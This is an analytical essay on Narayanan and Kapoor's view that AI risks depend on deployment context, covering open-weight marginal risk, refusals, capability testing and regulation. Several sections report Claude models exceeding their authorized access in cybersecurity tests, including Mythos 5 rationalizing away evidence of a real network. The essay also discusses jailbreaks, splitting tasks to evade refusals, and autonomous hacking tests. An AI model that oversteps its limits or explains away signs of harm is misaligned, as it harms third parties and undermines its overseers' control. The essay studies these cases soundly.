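# Narayanan and Kapoor on why AI's risks and impacts are not properties of models

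## The authors, their three works and the view they oppose

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who write about how artificial intelligence affects society. They hold that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge whether an AI model is safe without knowing who will use it and how. They also hold that AI will change society only as fast as people and organizations rearrange their work around it, which they expect to take decades.

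Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor completed his doctorate at Princeton and, according to his own page, will join the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in fall 2027. Together they wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and a newsletter of the same name, both mostly about what AI was already doing or about to do. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* because, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wanted to spend more time on AI's medium-term future. In November 2026 they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

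Most of this work concerns whether a company or regulator can tell, before a general-purpose model is released, how it will affect society. Such a model can write a letter, fix a program or explain a chemistry problem. Much AI policy assumes that companies and regulators can predict at least the worst outcomes by testing the model for dangerous abilities, and can then train those abilities away or withhold the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests can show what a model is able to do, but seldom what harm will follow, because the harm depends mostly on factors outside the model.

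### A model and its surroundings

The argument depends on a few distinctions that people blur in everyday talk about "AI". A dental practice that uses an AI assistant to answer patients' messages and book appointments can illustrate them.

The *model* is the trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers that the practice never handles directly. The practice buys a *system*, which combines the model with a chat window, a connection to the calendar, permissions that determine which patient records it can open, a filter on what it may send out, and a log for the staff to read. The *deployment context* is broader and covers who uses the system, for what purpose, with what access and under what safeguards. With the same model, the assistant can do little damage if a receptionist confirms every booking, but it can do more if it runs overnight with authority to issue refunds.

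*Misuse* is harm that a person causes by using AI for a bad end. Someone might pose as a patient to get a neighbor's treatment history from a dental practice's AI assistant, or use the same model at home to forge a dentist's note for an employer. *Alignment* is training that makes a model act as its developer or user intends, including training it to refuse harmful requests, such as the one for the neighbor's records. *Misalignment* is when a model acts against the intent of its developer or user, with no ill-intentioned user involved. An assistant told to keep the calendar full might start booking patients for treatments they do not need, which nobody at the practice wanted. *Red teaming* is deliberately probing for harmful behavior or uses, for instance by paying people to spend a week trying to persuade the assistant to reveal other patients' data.

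Finally, the practice might download an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, and run it on its own computer. Patient data would never leave the building, but the developer could not see what the practice did with the model, stop the practice from retraining it, or take it back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call such a model an "open foundation model". Their definition requires only that the parameters be available, so the developer may keep the training data and code private.

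### The practices they criticize

In March 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published a newsletter post titled *AI safety is not a model property*. It opens with four practices. They argue that all four rest on the assumption that safety is a property of the model, which is so familiar that people rarely state it.

Companies invest heavily in red teaming their models before release. Researchers work on making alignment less brittle, since users keep finding ways around models' trained refusals. Some safety advocates want to restrict open-weight models because of the special risks they might pose. Policymakers look for a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, above which models should be regulated. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that policymakers had settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily".

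Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that red teaming and alignment have a place, but they think people rely on them too much. They suggest that the assumption that safety is a property of models is popular because it would suit everyone if it were true. A company could establish that its model was safe enough to release, researchers could treat safety as a technical problem, and courts would know whom to hold liable when a guarantee failed.

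A stronger reason than convenience for working on the model is that few organizations can train the most capable models, while an enormous number of people can use them. A safeguard built into the model is present in every deployment, including at a dental practice that has never considered security. Anyone who wants to move the main defenses elsewhere has to explain who will build them in all those places, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same post that such defenses "impose a great cost on the rest of society".

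Nearly three years later, the laboratories still work on safety at the level of the model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, teaches models like Anthropic's to be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. He was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a new limit on models. Laboratories would track pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and commit not to pass a given value until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached some milestone. The proposal is motivated by concern about AI that improves itself without human oversight, so it does not address the argument of the 2024 post, which dealt mainly with misuse. But it shows that the people who build these models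 still find it natural to base a safety rule on a number measured on the model.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, as passed by the legislature in 2025, still identifies frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations, although Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report republished by the research group GovAI, explains that the law's duties, however, leave companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies are empowered to check their claims. Narayanan and Kapoor have little reason to object to these duties, since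 they count transparency among the few measures that help whatever one believes about AI's future.

The view Narayanan and Kapoor oppose has gained ground in Washington. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three federal bills under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block models it found dangerous. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released, which they say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Such a rule matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one that was wrongly approved. The White House has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This is closer to something Narayanan and Kapoor asked for in 2024, when they argued that third parties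 should lead red teaming because a developer has little to gain from discovering a misuse it cannot prevent.

### What each work claims

The open-models paper is the earliest of the three, dated February 27, 2024. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse linked to open-weight models and found that in most cases, existing studies did not show how much danger these models add beyond what criminals could already do with a search engine or a closed model. They call this added danger *marginal risk* and provide a six-step framework for assessing it. They note that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model, and that it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. They also leave AI takeover scenarios aside.

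The 2024 paper has 25 authors, from universities, non-profits and companies including Meta and GitHub. It is about the state of the evidence on misuse. Having co-written it does not mean that the other 23 support the broader view of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor published in 2025.

In the March 2024 post, the two authors claim more generally that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone. The post is mainly about misuse, in which they include non-malicious cases such as students cheating on homework. They think the argument also applies to many accidents and other failures, "though less strongly", but they do not work through those cases. One exception they list is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of how anyone uses it.

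The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on April 15, 2025, is far broader. The authors count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They intend the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice to treat it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They say they are "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition" and describing what they take to be the median outcome, without putting probabilities on it. They leave out military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. That is a large omission for an essay about AI's risks, and nobody can fairly cite the essay as reassurance about autonomous weapons.

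The Knight Institute essay also stretches the 2024 post's argument to cover misalignment. In the post, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenses have to sit outside the model because the model lacks information about its user's purpose, as when someone requests an ordinary-looking email for use in a fraud. In the essay, they place the primary defense against misalignment outside the model too, but misalignment involves no user with a hidden purpose, so the original reason does not apply. They give other reasons: organizations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones, and existing financial and safety controls would catch many failures. Those are claims about how institutions behave, and a reader could accept everything in the 2024 post and still doubt them.

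Narayanan and Kapoor have restated the position several times since. In the 2025 guide they said it would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. They added that any need to revise it lay too far ahead for anyone to usefully anticipate. Narayanan was a little more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and said one could come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI in a repeating loop. He largely kept to the position, though, arguing that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

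### From capability to impact

The three works share an account of how AI comes to affect people. A *capability* is something a model can do, such as understanding a patient's rambling message about a toothache. An *application* is a product that uses the capability, here the booking assistant with its calendar connection and permissions. *Adoption* is actual use, and it comes in degrees, so a practice that pays for the assistant but opens it twice a month has barely adopted it. *Impact* is what changes as a result, such as shorter waits, a receptionist with a different job or a leak of medical records. *Diffusion* is the authors' word for the wider social process by which adoption spreads and deepens. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan added a stage after early adoption called adaptation, in which organizations rebuild themselves around the technology. He thinks this takes decades and has not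 really started even among software engineers, who took up AI early.

If many steps separate a technology from its social effects, understanding the technology well helps less in predicting those effects than one might hope. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in the 2025 guide. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, published predictions for the next five years. By their account he was eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects, which he conceded in conversation with one of them. They add that the harms of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. One forecaster and a couple of cases are thin evidence, but they support the argument. They are also awkward for the authors, whose forecast that AI's effects will come slowly is also a prediction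 about social effects.

The chain supports three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The context claim is that a question about safety has no answer until someone specifies a use. The location claim is that the main defenses belong downstream, near where harm would occur. An example is the dental practice's rule that a person must approve refunds. The pace claim is that AI's large effects on the economy and society will take decades to arrive.

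One can hold the first without the second, and Narayanan and Kapoor come close to doing so in a correction to the 2024 post. A model asked for a sexual image lacks the information to determine whether the person depicted has consented, so the context claim applies in full. They still accept that a developer may sensibly train its model to refuse all such images, because society loses little from blanket refusal here, whereas it would lose a great deal if models refused to write any email. Where to put a defense therefore depends on what society would lose as well as on who has the relevant information.

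The claim that AI diffuses slowly also needs its own support, and slow diffusion offers less protection than it may seem to. A hospital or law firm has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before AI changes much about how it works, but a criminal with a laptop can misuse a new capability the week it appears. Slow diffusion may give society time to build downstream defenses against harms that also spread slowly, but it is much less reassuring about harms that need only one early adopter.

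## Why they say a model cannot be judged safe apart from its use

Narayanan and Kapoor rest the context claim mainly on an argument about missing information. It does not depend on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, which they think developers might eventually fix. The misuse they describe in the 2024 post needs no trick, because the criminal asks for something a well-behaved model ought to provide. They do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

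1. For most kinds of misuse, whether an output does harm depends on what someone does with it afterwards.
2. A person who means harm can keep that information from the model.
3. A model can treat two requests differently only if something in what it receives is different.
4. So when a guilty request looks just like an innocent one, the model has to refuse both or serve both.

They conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to sit outside the model.

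Narayanan and Kapoor's leading example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the criminal never gives the model.

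The model can do little about this. Suppose it receives 10,000 identical requests for a short email telling a colleague that a deadline is near and asking her to open the attached document. Ten come from criminals. If the model refuses every request, it stops ten criminals and turns away 9,990 other people. If it refuses half at random, it stops about five criminals and turns away about 4,995 others. Either way, it turns away 999 innocent people for each criminal it stops. A more intelligent model would do no better, because the requests are identical. An email scanner that can inspect the attachment has at least some evidence of whether the email is malicious.

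Real requests are seldom identical. Suppose eight of the ten criminals also ask for the style of a particular bank, and so do 192 innocent users. A model that refuses those 200 requests turns away 24 innocent users for each criminal it stops, and it stops the criminals only until they learn to leave out the bank. So how far the argument applies depends on how much people reveal when they ask. The post gives examples of this but no measurements.

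In another example, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the information a bioterrorist might want from a model is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are practical ones in the laboratory and beyond. A model might help with those too, but most of the questions would be about ordinary biology, so guaranteeing that a model never helped would mean making it refuse all bioengineering questions. With disinformation, even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist, who could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

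### When refusing everyone is worth it

Even if the model cannot tell guilty requests from innocent ones, it does not follow that it should answer them. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from people who mean harm, *H* the harm prevented by refusing one of them, and *C* the cost of refusing one innocent person. Refusing every request of that kind does more good than harm when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

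In the email example *p* is 0.001, so *H* would have to be more than 999 times *C*. That is hard to believe, since a criminal can write the email by hand if the model refuses. When the request is for help making a pathogen, *H* could be enormous, and a blanket refusal might be right even though the model cannot distinguish a student from a terrorist. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that *H* is small there too, because the model adds little to what is already available. They may be right, but the argument from missing information does not support that claim about marginal risk.

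The same comparison explains the exceptions they allow. For AI-generated child sexual abuse material, *p* is effectively 1, because no request for it is innocent. They put the reproduction of memorized copyrighted text in the same class. They also included non-consensual intimate imagery until a reader raised the problem of consent. In their correction, they effectively say that *C* is low for such imagery, and add that a developer can try to make the model refuse all such requests, "at least for closed models".

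They also allow for studying models when the concern is wrong answers rather than misuse. They cite an AI Democracy Projects investigation that found most models often answered questions about elections incorrectly. An evaluator can tell that a polling date is wrong without knowing why a voter asked for it.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in 2024 that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. At other times, O'Keefe held, it is better to intervene on the system or the deployment context. Choosing between them takes skill and careful consideration, and blanket statements do not help.

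This is a fair reply to the post's title, but there is less disagreement over its text, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that red teaming and alignment are useful, and O'Keefe accepts that many interventions belong elsewhere. They also mean different things by "model property". Narayanan and Kapoor would call safety a model property if someone could tell from the model alone whether it was safe, while O'Keefe is asking where an intervention does some good. A developer can have good reason to train refusals into a model even when nobody can tell from the model alone whether it is safe, and both sides could accept intimate imagery as an example.

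They still disagree about the default. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on the model, whereas O'Keefe wants to decide case by case. The inequality supports O'Keefe's approach here, because *p*, *H* and *C* vary so much between kinds of request. For everyday requests like the email, though, it gives the same answer as Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Agents, accounts and one model sold as two

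The second premise, that a criminal can hide the purpose of a request from the model, was easier to accept in March 2024, when most people used a language model by typing a question and copying the answer. Models now often work as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. If a criminal asks an agent to run a whole fraud, it has to write the email, build the false login page and collect the passwords, and the purpose becomes hard to hide as these steps add up.

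The criminal can still divide the job into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a separate session. But this takes work and gives up some of the automation that made the agent attractive. A program could do the dividing, perhaps with an open-weight model that nobody is monitoring, so having to divide the job hinders the criminal but doesn't stop them. A user can also give an agent false context, such as that its target is fictional or that the owner has agreed to a security test, and the agent may have no way to check. I expect trained refusals to help more against fully automated crime than against a single email, but not to solve the problem.

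Reviewing a whole account avoids much of this problem. In the invented example, suppose all ten criminal requests came from one customer, who had also asked for a copy of a bank's login page. The account's history might reveal the customer's intent even if no single request did. Narayanan and Kapoor note in a footnote to the 2024 post that an analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of queries, and sometimes the finished attack, as evidence of intent. They add that companies had published too little for outsiders to know how well such monitoring worked. According to the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic has introduced 30-day retention of business customers' traffic with its most capable class of models, for safety purposes. Retention makes it possible to review many requests together, but it doesn't show that such reviews catch anyone. It also doesn't help with models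 that people have downloaded and run themselves.

Anthropic's current top models illustrate the context claim well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards. Anyone asking whether "the model" was safe to release would have to specify which product they meant and to whom Anthropic was selling it. The application process also supplies some of what Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 was missing, since Anthropic learns who the customer is before the first request.

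The safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company admitted that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified interventions, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken one. Anthropic evidently found this drawback acceptable for biology and cybersecurity, where the 2024 post suggested it would be too great.

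The example gives less support to the claim about where defenses should be placed. The developer runs these defenses, which are part of the system and the terms of access. They are outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but far upstream of the email filter or the laboratory. Anthropic also needed to know what the model could do before deciding who should have which version.

### What testing a model is good for

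Narayanan and Kapoor say red teaming should find out what the newest models enable attackers to do, so that defenders get early warning. If a model could carry out a complex attack from start to finish, for example, the people who protect networks would want to know before criminals did. Testers usually ask whether people can misuse a model, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider pointless because the answer is always yes.

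Such tests require powerful offensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to avoid building these tools, because a developer that found its model was good at hacking would have to admit to releasing it despite knowing this. They therefore want third parties to lead the testing, though they caution that much of the early evidence on biological risk came from groups funded by a small number of effective altruism organizations.

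The prediction about incentives has not held up well. At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". The company had less reason to avoid finding this out because it could restrict the model to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The worry applies better to a developer that plans to release its model's weights, since it cannot choose who uses them. Outside testers remain useful in either case, because a company that profits from a launch should not be the only judge of it.

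Narayanan and Kapoor also complained that tests of biological risk measured access to information and ignored everything else an attacker would need. Tests have since partly addressed this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes assessments in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without a model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. These assessments measure how people perform with a model in a setting that someone has to specify.

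Even so, the results can be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's findings from a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and teams had operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's next threshold but is not convinced that the method would reveal a dangerous jump in advance, a problem that applies whoever runs the tests.

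Training compute is a much cruder measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 skepticism about it looks right. Some of the Claude models that Kaplan places under the 10^26 line advanced the frontier, so a regulator who looked only above that line would have missed them. Pretraining loss has a similar weakness. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three successive models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, because later training had improved them.

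This counts against using compute as a stand-in for capability, but not against measuring capability itself. Anthropic proposes to measure capability, along with whether models can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. A capability test can even show that a model is safe in a limited sense, without any context. If a model cannot help with a task under any reasonable conditions, it is safe with respect to that task whoever uses it, at least until someone retrains it or gives it better tools. The argument about context applies once the model can help with the task.

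### Whether the argument extends to misalignment

Misalignment involves no user hiding a purpose, so Narayanan and Kapoor need other reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is really zero and that further observation or research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already set, and the 2% reflected the limits of the measurements. Further observations resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because an estimate of its likelihood mostly reflects the unpredictability of events, which better instruments would not remove.

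The comparison is useful, but it does not show that a speculative risk deserves little attention. Astronomers responded to YR4 by measuring it as fast as they could. They also knew which measurements would settle the matter, and nobody knows of equivalent measurements for misalignment. Part of the difficulty is that future models' behavior will depend on training choices that companies have yet to make, so the risk has some of the unpredictability of war as well as the uncertainty of the asteroid.

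The essay's other reason is that a system must do well at minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones. If a robot took an order to fetch paperclips quickly as permission to steal them, its owner would take it out of service long before letting it run a factory. This plausibly describes careful organizations, but it assumes that failures in minor tasks do little harm, that someone notices them, and that good conduct in a trial predicts good conduct later.

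A series of incidents in 2026 tested some of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have.

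Much of this fits the view that safety depends on a model's surroundings. An action that is an exercise in a simulation is a break-in on a real network. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up. A fault in the test software kept the session going, and the model eventually entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) attributes the incident to an environment that accidentally misled the model.

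That explanation is too generous to Claude Mythos 5, the model in another case. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, but Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence of the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this plainer, the model still went ahead, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model, which identified 79% of them as signs of a real system, compared with 1% in the model's reasoning during the incident.

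The model had the information it needed and discounted it, nearly the opposite of the phishing case. A tendency to explain away evidence to finish a task is a fact about the model, and it may well show up in other deployments, although the damage will depend on what the model can reach. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentioned a separate test in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorized actions. A configuration mistake cannot explain that result, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

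None of these cases was a catastrophe, and in the four that Anthropic assessed, it found that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. Catastrophic misalignment therefore remains speculative in the essay's sense, but misalignment has already harmed outsiders. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is weak evidence about how often models would behave this way, because a great many of those sessions offered no comparable opportunity.

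This is stronger evidence against the idea of proving a system in minor tasks than against the claim about context. The trial itself caused the harm, before any organization had entrusted the models with the kind of work the essay describes, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see AI's risks as arising "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". The Opus 4.6 intrusion took place in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, while assembling transcripts for the independent evaluation group METR. By then the company had already launched Mythos 5.

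## Marginal risk: what a released model adds to existing danger

Refusing a dangerous request does little good if the person asking can get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues apply this reasoning to open-weight models with their idea of marginal risk, which is a difference between two situations:

marginal risk = *R*(with the release) − *R*(baseline),

where *R* is the expected harm from one kind of misuse. It can be negative, if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

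A released model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of fraud would cost the public $100 million a year if criminals had only web search, $110 million if they also had closed models, and $116 million if they had last year's open-weight models too. A new open-weight model raises the cost to $118 million. That is $18 million more than with web search alone, $8 million more than with web search and closed models, and $2 million more than with everything criminals can already use. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the $2 million figure. A legislature deciding whether to allow open-weight models at all needs the $8 million figure, because it measures what all open-weight models together add to the risk from closed ones.

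Open-weight models can add danger that closed models do not, because their developers give up control over customization, monitoring and recall. When Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users easily got around its filters against sexual images. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated even advanced methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Keeping that knowledge out of the training data works better. A fair comparison also has to include the failures of closed models, which, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, people can jailbreak and sometimes retrain.

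### Six steps and two cases

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six steps from threat modeling in computer security. They applied the steps to two misuses of AI as they stood in early 2024: finding security flaws in software and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Step | Automated vulnerability detection | Digitally altered intimate imagery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat: who would do what? | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, search software for flaws they can exploit. | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures or people they know. |
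| 2. Existing risk, without open-weight models | Attackers already have free tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools. One Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualized images of women. |
| 3. Existing defenses | Organizations layer their protections, scan their own software and pay outsiders to report flaws. | Platforms can take down known images, but the software has spread widely and runs on ordinary devices. |
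| 4. Evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open-weight models. | Several real incidents had caused clear harm. Non-experts could easily use models customized to depict a particular person. |
| 5. Ease of defense | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems. | Limiting the spread of the models is not feasible. Acting against specialized versions and the images themselves is. |
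| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defense will not change dramatically. | People will go on misusing models already released, and can share the images on anonymous or encrypted platforms. |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for vulnerability detection and considerable for intimate imagery. The first judgment does not cover writing malicious software, a separate threat that needs its own analysis. For vulnerability detection, the judgment was reasonable for its time. They gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same flawed code, and both spotted the problem. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to tell a criminal making this request from a programmer checking their own work.

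The authors then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse linked to open-weight models. Only a 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material fully addressed all six steps. As a baseline, it found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it covered. It also gave evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models.

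The other six studies mostly described the threat clearly but did not make the full comparison. The studies on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons got no credit for evidence of marginal risk, while those on voice cloning and intimate imagery got partial credit. The biology study did not compare a model's help to what was already available on the internet. The disinformation study showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger.

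One study per topic is too few to survey the field, and the authors say that an incomplete score does not make a study wrong. It means the study did not show that open-weight models add danger, which is different from showing that they add none. Until someone has better evidence, the decision to release a model depends on who has the burden of proof. One reason for caution is that a developer can release a withheld model later, but nobody can recall a released one.

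An executive order required the US Commerce Department to report on open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, used marginal risk as its standard in the July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that point and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

Most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, according to a November 2026 framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But the report they cite for this dates from January 2025, so it is weak evidence about testing in late 2026.

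Even with better comparisons, the framework would still have some of the limits that Kapoor and colleagues admit. It leaves out benefits and unforeseen dangers, and it cannot make anyone act on its results. To reduce intimate imagery, for example, model developers would have to coordinate with social media companies and with CivitAI, a site that hosts customized image models.

### When small additions add up

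Almost any new release can look harmless when compared with the models already available. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable on its own. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so if each of 20 releases raises the risk by 4%, the total risk more than doubles.

This is a good objection to using only the latest baseline, but its implications depend on who is deciding. A developer that withholds its model may prevent only its own 4%, or less if a rival releases something similar the next month. A government making a rule for all developers should consider the whole increase. The 2024 framework allows hypothetical baselines, so an evaluator could report the added risk against both current models and those available at the start of 2024, along with any improvement in defenses since then.

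The November 2026 framework has a version of the same problem. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. As closed models improve, an open-weight model whose abilities haven't changed could qualify for lighter measures without being any less dangerous.

The best closed model is also a poor baseline if its safeguards stop criminals from using its most dangerous abilities. An open-weight model could be far less capable and still be the most useful one a criminal can get. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending a lower danger threshold for open-weight models and asking developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights.

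### Hacking after Astra

The 2024 verdict on vulnerability detection was based on the assumption that the *offense-defense balance*, whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, would not change dramatically as models improved. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

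The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both Astra models are closed, so the test does not measure what any open-weight model adds. It also measured only offense, while the owner of a real network could use the same model to find and fix the weak points first.

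Even so, the 2024 conclusion no longer seems reliable for models this capable. Releasing Llama 2 added little danger when both it and ChatGPT could find a flaw and neither refused. Developers of closed models now block much more. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers higher risk. An open-weight model as capable as Astra would give criminals much of the help those safeguards block. Releasing an equally capable open-weight model therefore adds more danger as closed models' safeguards improve.

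Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026 without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said AI was making attacks faster and cheaper, largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers.

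This is some of the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues could not find in 2024, though it does not separate the contribution of open-weight models from that of the resellers. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses being attacked was new. But a hospital that has put off fixing a known weakness is in more danger if criminals can search for it faster and more cheaply.

The verdict also assumed that defenders would have better access to AI tools and invest in using them. In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because they expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, and most defenders are organizations.

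### Biology at the bench and on a screen

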